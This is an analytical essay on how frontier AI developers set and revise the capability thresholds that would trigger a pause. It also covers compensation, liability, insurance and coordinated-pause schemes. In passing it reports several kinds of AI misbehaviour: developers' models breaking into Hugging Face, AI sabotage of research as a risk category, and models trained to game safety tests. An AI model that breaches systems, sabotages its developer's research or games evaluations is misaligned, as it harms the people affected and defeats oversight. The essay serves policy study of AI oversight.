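| AI research | Lower level: does all the work of an entry-level researcher. Upper level: dramatically speeds up progress | Could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or the pace of progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation |
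| Advanced weapons | Substantially helps state programmes with moderate resources | Significantly helps expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Lets a well-funded team do without a world-leading specialist and cause damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Under version 3.4, the pace of AI progress counts as doubled only if it is twice the fastest earlier rate as well as twice what it would be without AI's help. Suppose AI capability rose by 10 points a year before automation and would now have slowed to 5, but AI's help keeps it at 10. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but progress would have to reach 20 points a year to cross this part of the threshold. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to catch acceleration, and a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect it.

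Version 3.0 removed the lower research threshold at a suspicious time. Two weeks before that version took effect, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its record of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". However, crossing it would have added little to the company's obligations. Version 2.2 required a security standard that Anthropic had already adopted, plus a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing the wrong goals, and Anthropic was already publishing a similar report on sabotage. Version 3.0 also added a threshold for sabotage by AI systems, which applies as soon as such sabotage is plausible.

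Between versions 3.0 and 3.4, Anthropic loosened the weapons threshold by raising the ability a model must have to meet it, and tightened it by lowering the damage that must be possible.

A developer can also stop tracking a danger, which has the same effect as setting its threshold too high to reach. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the dangers it covers and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research. It also gave AI self-improvement its own category.

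### Asking for stronger evidence

One of Anthropic's early revisions tightened its policy by letting doubt about a model's capabilities trigger stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and required its staff to show that each model was comfortably below the thresholds. If they could not, version 2.2 of the policy says, "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

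The 2024 revision also loosened other rules. Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six and dropped a required safety buffer between a model and the next threshold because nobody could measure the buffer reliably. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, which had triggered stricter safeguards, became a checkpoint that triggers more testing.

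OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement requires evidence that may be impossible to obtain in time. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The framework includes no test for a superhuman research scientist. It gives the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model as an example of a generation, but no way to tell whether a later step is equally large. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would make 30 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate in those six months before the second condition applied. At the framework's example speed of four weeks per generation, that is about six generations of models.

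The framework partly addresses this criticism. OpenAI's internal advisory group decides by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so no single measurement has to be conclusive. Models that OpenAI expects to become Critical also need extra safeguards during development. An earlier level, "High", requires stronger security for a model as useful as giving every researcher a capable engineering assistant. These provisions let OpenAI act early, but don't require it to call any particular result Critical.

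Anthropic has the same problem as OpenAI, and says that its own research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews earlier complaints that reasonable people could disagree about phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance". It cites a better standard from the UK government, under which several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

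### Comparing a model with its rivals

Meta's framework, in the version METR examined, sets thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, that wording excludes a model that gives terrorists dangerous help if a rival's model already gives the same help. This makes some sense, because withholding the second model may prevent very little harm. But if every developer follows the rule, total risk can grow without anyone having to stop.

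Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% without AI, and each developer would hold back a model that added one percentage point. Developers then release ten models in turn, each adding half a point to the risk from the best model already available. No developer has to hold back a model, and the yearly chance reaches 6%. If the developers had measured every model against a world without AI, the second release would have reached the limit.

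A fixed baseline avoids this drift. OpenAI compares a model's help with known biological threats to that of the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's version 3.4 compares help with novel weapons to that of the best AI models of 2023. However, OpenAI's advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' deployed models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, so safeguards can weaken even if the capability threshold stays the same.

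A separate OpenAI clause lets the company adjust its own requirements for a kind of danger if a rival releases a system rated High or Critical for that danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

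The announcement would at least let outsiders see that OpenAI was using the clause. The other conditions depend on how unsafe the rival is. If the rival's model has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could greatly weaken its own safeguards and still be more protective than the rival. Once an unsafe model is available, a second one may add little to the overall risk, which is how the risk in the example rose to 6%.

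OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and published a separate document for California and EU law. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, but the company does not appear to have published a new version of the clause.

Anthropic made its duty to pause depend on rivals in a different way. Version 3.4 requires it to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a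 model has contained the risk. It must then delay until it is at least as safe as those competitors.

Neither duty applies if a careless rival is close behind, or if Anthropic cannot tell how close its rivals are. Version 3.4 can therefore release Anthropic from the duty to wait when it is uncertain about another developer's model, whereas version 2.2 required it to act when it was uncertain about its own.

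The later version adds some protection. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its rivals are dangerous anyway, both its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the decision. Anthropic must also publish how it compared itself with competitors, and acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. In version 3.1, Anthropic made explicit that it may pause even when the policy does not require it, and in version 3.4 it said it would "strongly consider" doing so.

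### Safeguards and discretion in place of a pause

Before April 2025, OpenAI would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework allowed the release of high-risk models with appropriate safeguards, and possibly of critical-risk ones if a rival had already released something similar. The old rule scored a model after its safeguards were in place, so a model with dangerous abilities could already have qualified for release if its safeguards reduced the risk to medium or below. The change is therefore smaller than it sounds. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the update as having "stronger requirements" for safeguards.

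Safeguards that work can make a pause unnecessary, which is good for everyone, but it matters who decides whether they work. Anthropic's original policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Version 2.2 of the policy still contained a training pause, but for models already in use it let the chief executive and another officer approve temporary measures that they judged equally protective. Among the options that met the safety criteria, the company would choose the one that least affected customers. Anthropic expected that stronger restrictions, such as withdrawing a model, would "rarely be necessary".

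*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed how much the twelve published frameworks commit their companies to do. It scored each against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers expect a framework to commit the company to pausing if the company cannot control the risk. They discuss this under risk analysis, along with how a company defines the risk it will accept. The median score for risk analysis was 17%. A framework that combined the twelve companies' best answers to each question would have scored only 39%.

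Stelling and colleagues found that most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. METR counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, but a framework can describe such a pause without firmly promising it. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and that some commitments had weakened without clear justification.

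The scores measure what a company has promised, which may differ from what it does, and the researchers acknowledge that scoring is partly subjective. AI companies also have far less experience than airlines or reactor operators, so low scores are partly to be expected. But some of the missing promises are not technically difficult. The gap between the median and the best available answers was widest in governance, where companies could adopt established practices such as internal audit. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on audit.

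### Acting on a danger that nobody can rule out

OpenAI has repeatedly treated models as more dangerous than it could prove they were. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as having reached the High level for biology. In February 2026 it did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in cybersecurity. In August it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and on 1 September it confirmed that classification.

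Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of version 3.0 that it similarly put safeguards in place for some models that had clearly come close to its thresholds, because it could not tell whether they had crossed them. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

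A developer needs much less evidence to say it "cannot rule out" a danger than to prove one. Suppose it considers a danger proven at a probability of 95% and ruled out below 5%. If a model has a 30% chance of being past the threshold, a developer that waits for proof would do nothing, while one that acts on any danger it cannot rule out would respond. A developer that acts at 5% is treating a missed danger as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and one that waits until 95% is treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed danger.

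These precautions are consistent with the claim that costs determine thresholds, because most of them triggered safeguards, which cost less than a pause. In the earlier invented example, the developer with rivals would pause only if the probability of danger exceeded 50%. The same developer should install filters and access controls above about 1% if they cost it $100 million. Anthropic says it was able to introduce its May 2025 safeguards "at reasonable costs".

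The Astra case is harder to explain this way. When OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level, it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. It did so on incomplete evidence, although the Hugging Face attack had just given it other reasons for caution.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after confirming that it was Critical, and limited access to its most powerful cyber abilities to a small group. The 2025 framework required the company to halt development at this level until it had specified suitable safeguards, but did not define them, so no reader could have predicted whether a Critical classification would delay a model for days or years.

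### Why developers revised their thresholds

If developers revised thresholds because they had learned more about the danger, we would expect some thresholds to rise and others to fall. If they were fixing bad drafting, the new wording should be clearer, and the changes should have no consistent direction. If they were under commercial pressure, the most expensive requirements should weaken most, particularly where keeping them could help rivals.

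Bad drafting clearly explains some of the changes. Anthropic rewrote its AI research threshold twice in the five months after version 3.0, each time because the previous wording was unclear. The 2024 changes also followed practical problems, including an evaluation that was three days late and a buffer that nobody could estimate. New knowledge may explain other changes, such as the extra weapons threshold that Anthropic added in March 2025 and the later revision that loosened its weapons threshold in some respects and tightened it in others.

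Neither explanation fits the change in the duty to pause. Since 2025, Anthropic has promised to publish and explain more. It now issues a risk report every three to six months, and the trust can request an outside review. But its promise to pause, which could cost far more, became conditional on rivals. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure, an explanation he considers oversimplified but not wrong.

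Anthropic itself gives competition as a reason, though it describes the problem as one of safety. It argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it could lose its ability to do safety research. It also says that one company may be unable to build some of the safeguards required for more capable models. Anthropic decided against defining those requirements in a way that made them easy to meet, because it thought this would defeat their purpose.

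This argument is weaker when the danger comes from the behaviour of the developer's own model, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. A revision motivated only by safety could have kept an unconditional duty to pause any model that might sabotage Anthropic's research, but version 3.4 has no such duty. Anthropic expects it can show that its models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, but says it cannot guarantee this.

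The missing duty is evidence of commercial pressure, but not proof. Anthropic's pause would again achieve less if a rival's faulty model could cause the same catastrophe. The company may also have wanted one simple rule for all severe risks.

The timing of revisions is also ambiguous. In May 2025, the month it first applied its new security standard, Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from the threats the standard had to withstand. It explained that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft. A company avoiding an expensive requirement would make such a change just before the requirement took effect, but so would a company that had only just worked out in detail what the requirement involved.

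California law may have given companies another reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. A six-week delay might cost Anthropic $0.8 billion or more, so the fine alone would not persuade a company to pause, but it could lead a cautious lawyer to change "will" to "may" in the framework.

Both companies paused more visibly in 2026, after these revisions, than before, which suggests that a weaker promise does not always mean fewer pauses. But a company that chooses when to pause can do so when it will lose little business, for example while it waits for new computers, whereas a binding threshold might stop it a week before its most important release.

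## Paying for false pauses, or charging for missed alarms

A developer would pause more readily if someone else paid for false pauses, or if it had to pay for more of the damage from missed alarms. In the threshold formula, *p* > *C*/(*C* + *sL*), compensation lowers *C*, the developer's cost of a false pause, and liability raises *s*, its share of the total loss *L*.

In the invented example, a missed alarm causes $200 billion of damage and the developer bears 5% of it. The threshold of a developer with rivals changes as follows:

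| Change | False pause costs it | Missed alarm costs it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $10 billion | 50% |
| It receives $6 billion for a false pause | $4 billion | $10 billion | 29% |
| Its share of the damage rises to 20% | $10 billion | $40 billion | 20% |
| Both of these changes | $4 billion | $40 billion | 9% |
| It bears all of the damage | $10 billion | $200 billion | 4.8% |
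| It receives full compensation | Nothing | $10 billion | 0% |

An alarm in that example has a 15.5% chance of being correct. The developer would still ignore it under either the $6 billion payment or the larger share of the damage alone, but would pause under both. To make the developer pause on its own, the payment would have to be about $8.2 billion, or the share of the damage about 27%.

Full compensation goes too far, because the developer would then pause at any alarm, even after a clean test, when the chance of danger is about 0.2%. In that case, society would lose $2 billion in idle equipment and missing services to avert an expected loss of about $0.45 billion. To match society's threshold of 1%, the payment should leave the developer with $0.1 billion of the cost of a pause. Liability alone cannot bring the threshold down that far, because even a developer that bore all the damage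 would count the $8 billion of business it lost to rivals as a cost, and most of that is no loss to society.

### Insurance for stopped power plants

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, covers its member utilities against accidental outages. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in the US utility Entergy's 2025 accounts, gives the terms. NEIL pays only if the outage results from property damage that it also insures. Payments start after a deductible period, during which the owner bears the whole loss. NEIL then pays the full weekly amount for 52 weeks, followed by 80% for another 110 weeks if the loss was nuclear, or 60% for another 52 weeks if it was not. Each $1 million of weekly cover is worth up to $140 million after a nuclear loss and about $83 million after any other loss, unless the plant reaches its policy limit first. *Nuclear Insurance*, from a utility's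 2002 annual report, lists war and ordinary wear and tear among the exclusions.

Insurance normally pays the owner nothing for a spurious trip, because the trip damages no property. The outage is also usually too short to qualify, since the reactor is back at full power in about eleven days. Ordinary business interruption policies for power plants start paying after 60 to 120 days, according to AEGIS, another mutual insurer for utilities. NEIL's cover also would not pay an owner who stopped a reactor early to inspect it and found nothing wrong. It protects owners against long and expensive repairs, and gives them little reason to accept a more sensitive trigger.

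AEGIS sells a policy closer to what a pausing developer would need. Its "contingent outage" policy covers unplanned stops and reductions in output, with no waiting period. The owner chooses the deductible and the length of cover, and AEGIS calculates the payment from public data without sending anyone to assess the claim. It can do this because electricity has a published market price. The policy is small, with a limit of $50 million per generating unit.

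Some utilities can recover the cost of an outage from their customers instead. In 2013 lifting equipment collapsed at Arkansas Nuclear One, killing a worker and shutting down one of the plant's two reactors. The other was already offline and stayed offline longer than planned. NEIL paid $50 million towards about $95 million of damage and restoration costs. The state regulator let the plant's owner, Entergy, keep $65.9 million of replacement power costs on its books, to recover from customers if a later review allowed it. Entergy gave up that claim in 2023. An AI developer that raised its prices to pay for a pause would lose more customers to rivals than a utility would.

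NEIL also has ways to discourage carelessness. It can change a plant's limits, deductibles and payment periods after inspecting it. If losses exceed its funds, it can charge every member extra, which could cost Entergy's companies about $76 million for the current year's policies. Each member therefore has a financial reason to want the others to run their plants well.

### Paying farmers to report disease

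A farmer who finds sick birds faces a choice much like a developer's. If the farmer reports them, the authorities may kill the whole flock. The farmer could instead sell the birds before anyone notices. Governments often pay for animals they order killed, partly so that farmers lose less money by reporting.

The payment has to arrive in time. In interviews for *The Perceived Value of Passive Animal Health Surveillance*, Vietnamese poultry farmers said compensation took several months to more than a year. Many had bought feed or medicine on credit and had to repay the debt within one production cycle, commonly two to four months, so they preferred to sell the birds for quick money. Some also thought government vets gave better support to their own relatives. These interviews explain why a farmer might not report disease, but they do not measure how many more would report it if the government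 paid faster.

Vietnam's compensation for African swine fever also suffered from changing rules, heavy paperwork and long delays, according to *An Assessment of the Economic Impacts of the 2019 African Swine Fever*. The paper draws on a theoretical study by Gramig and colleagues, who point out that farmers decide separately how much to spend on keeping disease out and whether to report it once it arrives. Gramig and colleagues would use compensation to reward prevention and fines to punish failure to report. If a government pays every farmer on the same terms, it takes over the whole risk, and farmers have less reason to protect their animals.

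In the United States, farmers must have a disease prevention plan to be compensated after an outbreak of a foreign animal disease. *Assessing and improving on-farm biosecurity knowledge and practices among swine producers* reports that only 33% of the pig farmers in an Illinois survey knew about this requirement. The survey had only about a dozen respondents, so the percentage is very uncertain. But a requirement can't improve prevention on farms whose owners don't know about it.

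Farmers may also sell animals before they have anything to report. *The Impact of Farmers' Strategic Behavior* models farmers who sell early because they expect the authorities to restrict the movement of animals in their area. Because tests miss some infections, even a farmer who obeys every rule can sell an infected animal. Paying farmers inside the restricted zone reduces the motive to sell early, if they know about the payment in advance and believe they will receive it. The payment can be limited to those most likely to sell. During the bluetongue outbreak of 2006–2008, France gave aid only to farmers who earned at least half their revenue from selling livestock and to producers of young beef calves.

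An AI developer could similarly rush out a model before an evaluation that might raise an alarm. Compensation would discourage this only if the developer knew the terms before it scheduled the release.

Private insurers have not been a dependable alternative to public payments. *Negotiating security and resilience* reports that several offered British poultry farmers cover for bird flu before 2021, but many withdrew as outbreaks became more frequent and severe. The few that remained charged more than most farmers could afford. One group of chicken farmers got cover by applying together, but an egg supplier's attempt to do the same failed.

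### Problems with a compensation fund for AI

Nobody appears to have published a detailed scheme for compensating AI developers that pause. A compensation fund would have to check claims with much less evidence than an insurer has after an accident at a power plant. It would often depend on the developer's own tests and could rarely establish whether the danger was real. It would therefore have to pay for every pause made in good faith, including the justified ones, which adds about 18% to the bill in the example.

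The fund would also have to distinguish a pause from an ordinary delay. If a model was going to be six weeks late anyway, its developer could collect $6 billion by calling the delay a pause. An outside evaluator could make such false claims harder by recording the tests, the threshold and the planned release date in advance, then confirming that the alarm occurred and the release stopped. The evaluator's income should not depend on whether the claim is approved. A developer that chose and paid the evaluator could favour one that accepted weak claims, and a fund short of money could favour one that rejected good claims.

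A false pause could cost a developer its lead over competitors, and that loss could be several times larger than the sales it misses during the pause. Nobody knows how much to pay for a lost lead. A compensation fund that covered only lost sales could leave out most of the cost, but one that accepted the developer's own estimate would give the developer a reason to exaggerate.

A fixed payment for each week of a confirmed pause would avoid arguments about the size of the loss. Index insurance works similarly, paying when a measurement such as rainfall crosses a set level, whatever the policyholder actually lost. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that this reduces moral hazard, the tendency to take less care or claim too readily when someone else pays. But the payment may be far from the true loss.

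Moral hazard creates a conflict between encouraging pauses and encouraging prevention. Suppose a developer pauses after every alarm and can spend $500 million on safeguards that reduce the chance of an alarm from 30% to 10%. If each pause costs the developer $10 billion, the safeguards save it $2 billion on average, far more than their price. If a fund pays $8.2 billion towards each pause, the developer bears only $1.8 billion and the safeguards save it about $360 million, so it would do better to skip them and claim more often. Yet $8.2 billion is the smallest payment that would make the developer in the worked example pause. The fund could avoid this conflict by paying only developers that already had the safeguards, much as the United States requires a prevention plan from farmers.

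Many people would object to paying a company for a danger it created. A farmer's animals often catch a disease from elsewhere, but an AI developer builds the model that causes the alarm. If a fund had paid OpenAI for the training it paused after its models broke into Hugging Face, it would have rewarded the company for its own security failure. The fund could refuse to pay for pauses that follow such incidents, but developers would then have a reason to conceal the incidents.

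An AI fund could also control how developers spend the money. Under NRC rules, a reactor's property insurance must pay to make the reactor safe and then to decontaminate it before the owner or its creditors receive anything. The AI fund could similarly pay for the security work or research needed to end the pause.

The bill could still be too large for private insurers. A single $8.2 billion payment would use up about two-fifths of the $20 billion that Trout considers the limit of commercial cover for one company. When Insurance Day published *NEIL facing largest payout ever after Duke decides to retire Crystal River*, NEIL's largest payout was $835 million. Several companies could also claim at once if their models shared the same danger.

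Developers might not want the insurance anyway. In the example, 11.6% of models raise an alarm, so a premium of about $950 million per model would just cover the expected claims. A developer that would otherwise ignore those alarms has no reason to pay this, so the law would have to require the insurance or the public would have to pay for it. The public might still benefit, because each $8.2 billion payment would avert an expected $31 billion of damage, and most of the payment would be a transfer to the developer rather than a loss to society.

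### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability avoids the problem of valuing a lost lead and makes the company that created the danger pay. However, the developer would need $40 billion to cover 20% of the damage in the example.

Compulsory insurance would get more money to victims without necessarily making the developer more careful. Suppose the law required the developer to buy $20 billion of cover on top of its own $10 billion. After a $200 billion disaster, victims would receive $30 billion instead of $10 billion, but the developer would still lose only $10 billion. The cover would change the developer's decision only if the insurer charged more for a risky release. If the premium equaled the insurer's full expected loss, the developer would in effect bear 15% of the damage and its threshold would fall to 25%, which is still too high for it to pause after the alarm in the example.

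An annual premium would not have even this effect, because the developer would already have paid it when the alarm came. The insurer would have to price each release after seeing the test results. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers should rely on such tests anyway, because AI changes too quickly for past losses to predict future ones.

For smaller accidents, insurance could make a developer less careful. An uninsured developer would lose its entire $10 billion in a $15 billion accident, while one with $20 billion of cover would lose little more than its deductible. Insurers can respond by raising deductibles, inspecting clients, or refusing to cover careless ones. Trout describes cases where insurers funded safety research and enforced safety codes, but also cases where they underpriced risks to win business or encouraged clients to hide information.

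Trout has also become less convinced that limited assets are the main problem. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) gave limited assets as a reason to make insurance compulsory. By 2025, Trout doubted that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of a major accident. If executives care mainly about winning the race, raising *s* will lower their thresholds less than the formula predicts.

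The worst losses could be far larger than any of these sums. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took additional precautions. Catastrophic harm included financial losses of more than $100 billion, five times Trout's limit for commercial insurance, but the experts could also have had other harms in mind, such as the collapse of democratic institutions. Their answers are also judgements rather than measured frequencies.

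US nuclear law combines insurance with shared liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each reactor site must carry $500 million of insurance for harm to the public. If an accident costs more, every participating reactor's owner owes up to $165.9 million per reactor, whoever was at fault. Entergy puts the total at about $16.3 billion and says the law limits liability to that amount. That $16.3 billion is far more than the roughly $71 million that, according to the NRC, insurers paid in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, but it would cover only about 8% of a $200 billion disaster.

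Liability can also discourage a developer from looking for danger. Suppose a court would make a developer pay 20% of the damage if its own test had raised an alarm, and 5% otherwise. The share is higher after an alarm because there would be a record that the developer knew of the risk. With 2% of models dangerous, as before, a developer that releases them all untested has an expected liability of $0.2 billion per model. If it tests them all, nine-tenths of the dangerous ones raise an alarm. It still releases every model that raises an alarm, because such a model has a 15.5% chance of being dangerous, which is below the developer's 20% threshold. Its expected liability rises to $0.74 billion per model, so testing would leave it $540 million worse off per model even if the test were free.

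Strict liability, which applies whether or not the developer was careless, would remove this penalty for testing because the test result would no longer affect the developer's share. A fine for failing to test could also help, like the fines Gramig and colleagues suggest for farmers who fail to report disease.

### Proposals for insuring AI catastrophes

Trout and colleagues propose that frontier developers form a mutual modelled on NEIL and insure one another against catastrophes. Each member would help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to insist that they follow good safety practices. The mutual could also fund safety research that benefits all its members. People from Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers contributed to the proposal, though not all of them necessarily endorse every part of it. Trout thinks such a mutual is unlikely to form unless the law requires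 developers to insure against catastrophes and bars each from setting up its own insurer.

For losses beyond the mutual's means, Trout and colleagues suggest a government guarantee and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Government money can create moral hazard too, and they cite evidence of this in the US terrorism insurance programme, which they call a straight subsidy. They prefer the nuclear arrangement, in which insurers and the industry pay before the government does.

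Charging a fee before any disaster would get around the developer's limited assets. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government provide compulsory insurance and charge each developer according to its risk, as estimated by a survey of experts that includes the developers. In the worked example, the fee for releasing the model after an alarm would be about $31 billion, and the developer would pause rather than pay it. The result would depend heavily on the experts' estimate of *p*, so developers would have a strong reason to dispute that estimate. The government would use the fees to match developers' own contributions to safety research, which makes the proposal a kind of safety subsidy.

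All of these proposals insure against the catastrophe rather than the pause, though a mutual could in principle cover both. In the example, rivals gain most of the $8 billion of business that the pausing developer loses, so the mutual could charge members that kept selling and use the money to cover some of the developer's loss. But those members would then have a reason to reject a competitor's claim, so someone outside the mutual would have to decide whether the pause qualified.

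## Pauses shared by the whole industry

If every frontier developer pauses at the same time, none of them loses customers to the others. In the worked example, a false pause then costs the developer only the direct $2 billion, and its threshold falls from 50% to 16.7%, the same as for a developer without rivals.

That is still slightly above 15.5%, the chance that an alarm in the example is correct, so the developer would ignore the alarm even if its rivals were willing to stop. But it would join them if it received about $0.16 billion in compensation for a false pause, or if its share of the damage rose from 5% to 5.5%. To pause alone, it would need $8.2 billion in compensation or a 27% share.

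Sharing pauses does not help outsiders, who would still bear 95% of the damage from a missed alarm. It also makes each false pause more expensive for society. If three developers stop instead of one, the direct cost rises from $2 billion to $6 billion, which raises society's threshold from 1% to about 3%. Customers also lose more, because they cannot switch to a rival's better model while their usual supplier is paused.

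### How a coordinated pause would work

Felstead, a legal researcher, regards a 2023 scheme by Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, as the most developed proposal for a shared pause. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops work on similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research.
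3. The developer, an auditor or a regulator notifies the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably under outside supervision.
5. Developers resume work once they reach a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Existing models stayed on sale during the pauses of 2026. A shared pause that also restricted models already in use would be much more expensive. Anthropic takes in about $1.3 billion a week, more than 80% of it from models less than six months old. Withdrawing those models for six weeks could cost the company more than $6 billion, though many customers would presumably go back to an older model.

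Alaga and Schuett leave open two important definitions: how similar a model must be before its developer has to stop, and how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause. They want a very high threshold because the scheme is so intrusive, but they also consider it crucial not to miss a dangerous model.

They describe four versions:

| Version | Who tests the models | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
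|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor, under a contract with each developer | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator, through fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

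Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least. They think the mutual auditor offers the best balance between what would help society and what developers might accept, and they eventually want a legal requirement. Under a contract, a developer can break the agreement and pay the penalty. In the worked example, if two paused rivals each lost $8 billion of business to a third developer that kept going, the third would gain $16 billion and save the $2 billion cost of its own pause. A penalty much below $18 billion might not deter it.

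A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when large-scale training resumes, if researchers keep finding better training methods in the meantime. To prevent this, Alaga and Schuett argue that a pause should slow research on capabilities as well as training and release. They also suggest limiting the data and computing power for safety work during a pause, because some safety techniques make models more capable. Those limits would help protect against a sudden jump, but they would also slow the research that is supposed to make the pause worthwhile.

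Developers might also train their models to pass the tests. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping some test questions private and using long evaluations with human testers, which are harder to game. They answer the objection that people would rely too heavily on the scheme by saying that nobody in the field expects one measure to be enough. Their response to the problem of false alarms is less persuasive. They argue that warnings about today's models can be justified as preparation for the next generation, but this would not restore the credibility of a scheme that had repeatedly stopped the industry for nothing.

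### When one false alarm stops everyone

A shared pause would produce more needless stops than separate pauses do. Suppose three developers each test a new model, all three models are safe, and each test has a 10% chance of a false alarm. If one alarm stops all three developers, they avoid a false pause only when every test comes back clean. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the chance of a false pause is about 27%. This assumes the tests' errors are independent. If the developers all used the same flawed test, they might get the false alarm together, and the figure would stay close to 10%.

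Each developer in the worked example would still prefer a shared pause to pausing alone. A 27% chance of losing $2 billion costs it $0.54 billion on average, while a 10% chance of losing $10 billion costs it $1 billion. Society does worse, because the expected direct cost of false alarms across the three companies rises from $0.6 billion to $1.6 billion.

The developers could require confirmation before everyone stops. One way is to run a second, independent test on the model that raised the alarm. Another is to wait until two of the three developers have an alarm. If each test catches 90% of dangerous models, the rules compare as follows:

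| What stops all three developers | False pause when all models are safe | Pause when all models are dangerous | Pause when only one is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single alarm | 27% | 99.9% | 92% |
| An alarm that a second test confirms | 3% | 99% | 81% |
| Alarms at two developers | 3% | 97% | 17% |

Waiting for a second developer to confirm an alarm works well if the models share the danger, but it is nearly useless if only one model has the fault. A second test on the same model works better in both cases. The developer could hold back its own model after the first alarm, while its rivals would stop only after the second. That way, the model would not go straight to market if the second test missed a real danger.

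Results from other developers can also show that an alarm is probably false. Suppose three models are so similar that either all are dangerous or none is, and the chance that all are dangerous is 2%. If one model's test raises an alarm and the other two are clean, the chance of danger is about 0.2%, compared with 15.5% based on the alarm alone. The case for making rivals pause depends on their models being similar, which also makes their test results evidence about the alarm, so an auditor should check those results before stopping them.

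Some developers might want a false alarm. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading company could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, or that a lagging company could do so to catch up. The lagging company would gain most if the pause covered only the most capable models, because it could keep training until it reached that level. Alaga and Schuett propose open evaluations and protection for whistleblowers. Faking a test result would probably involve several teams, and someone might report it. But a company could also trigger a false alarm without faking anything, by choosing an oversensitive test.

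Sharing the pause gives a developer less reason to hide a real alarm, since disclosing it costs $2 billion instead of $10 billion. However, its alarms would now cost its rivals money too, and they might press the auditor to use a less sensitive test. The pressure to raise the threshold would then come from the whole industry.

### Offers to stop if others do

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI systems that design their own successors. The company said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. The company also said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what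 ends it and who decides.

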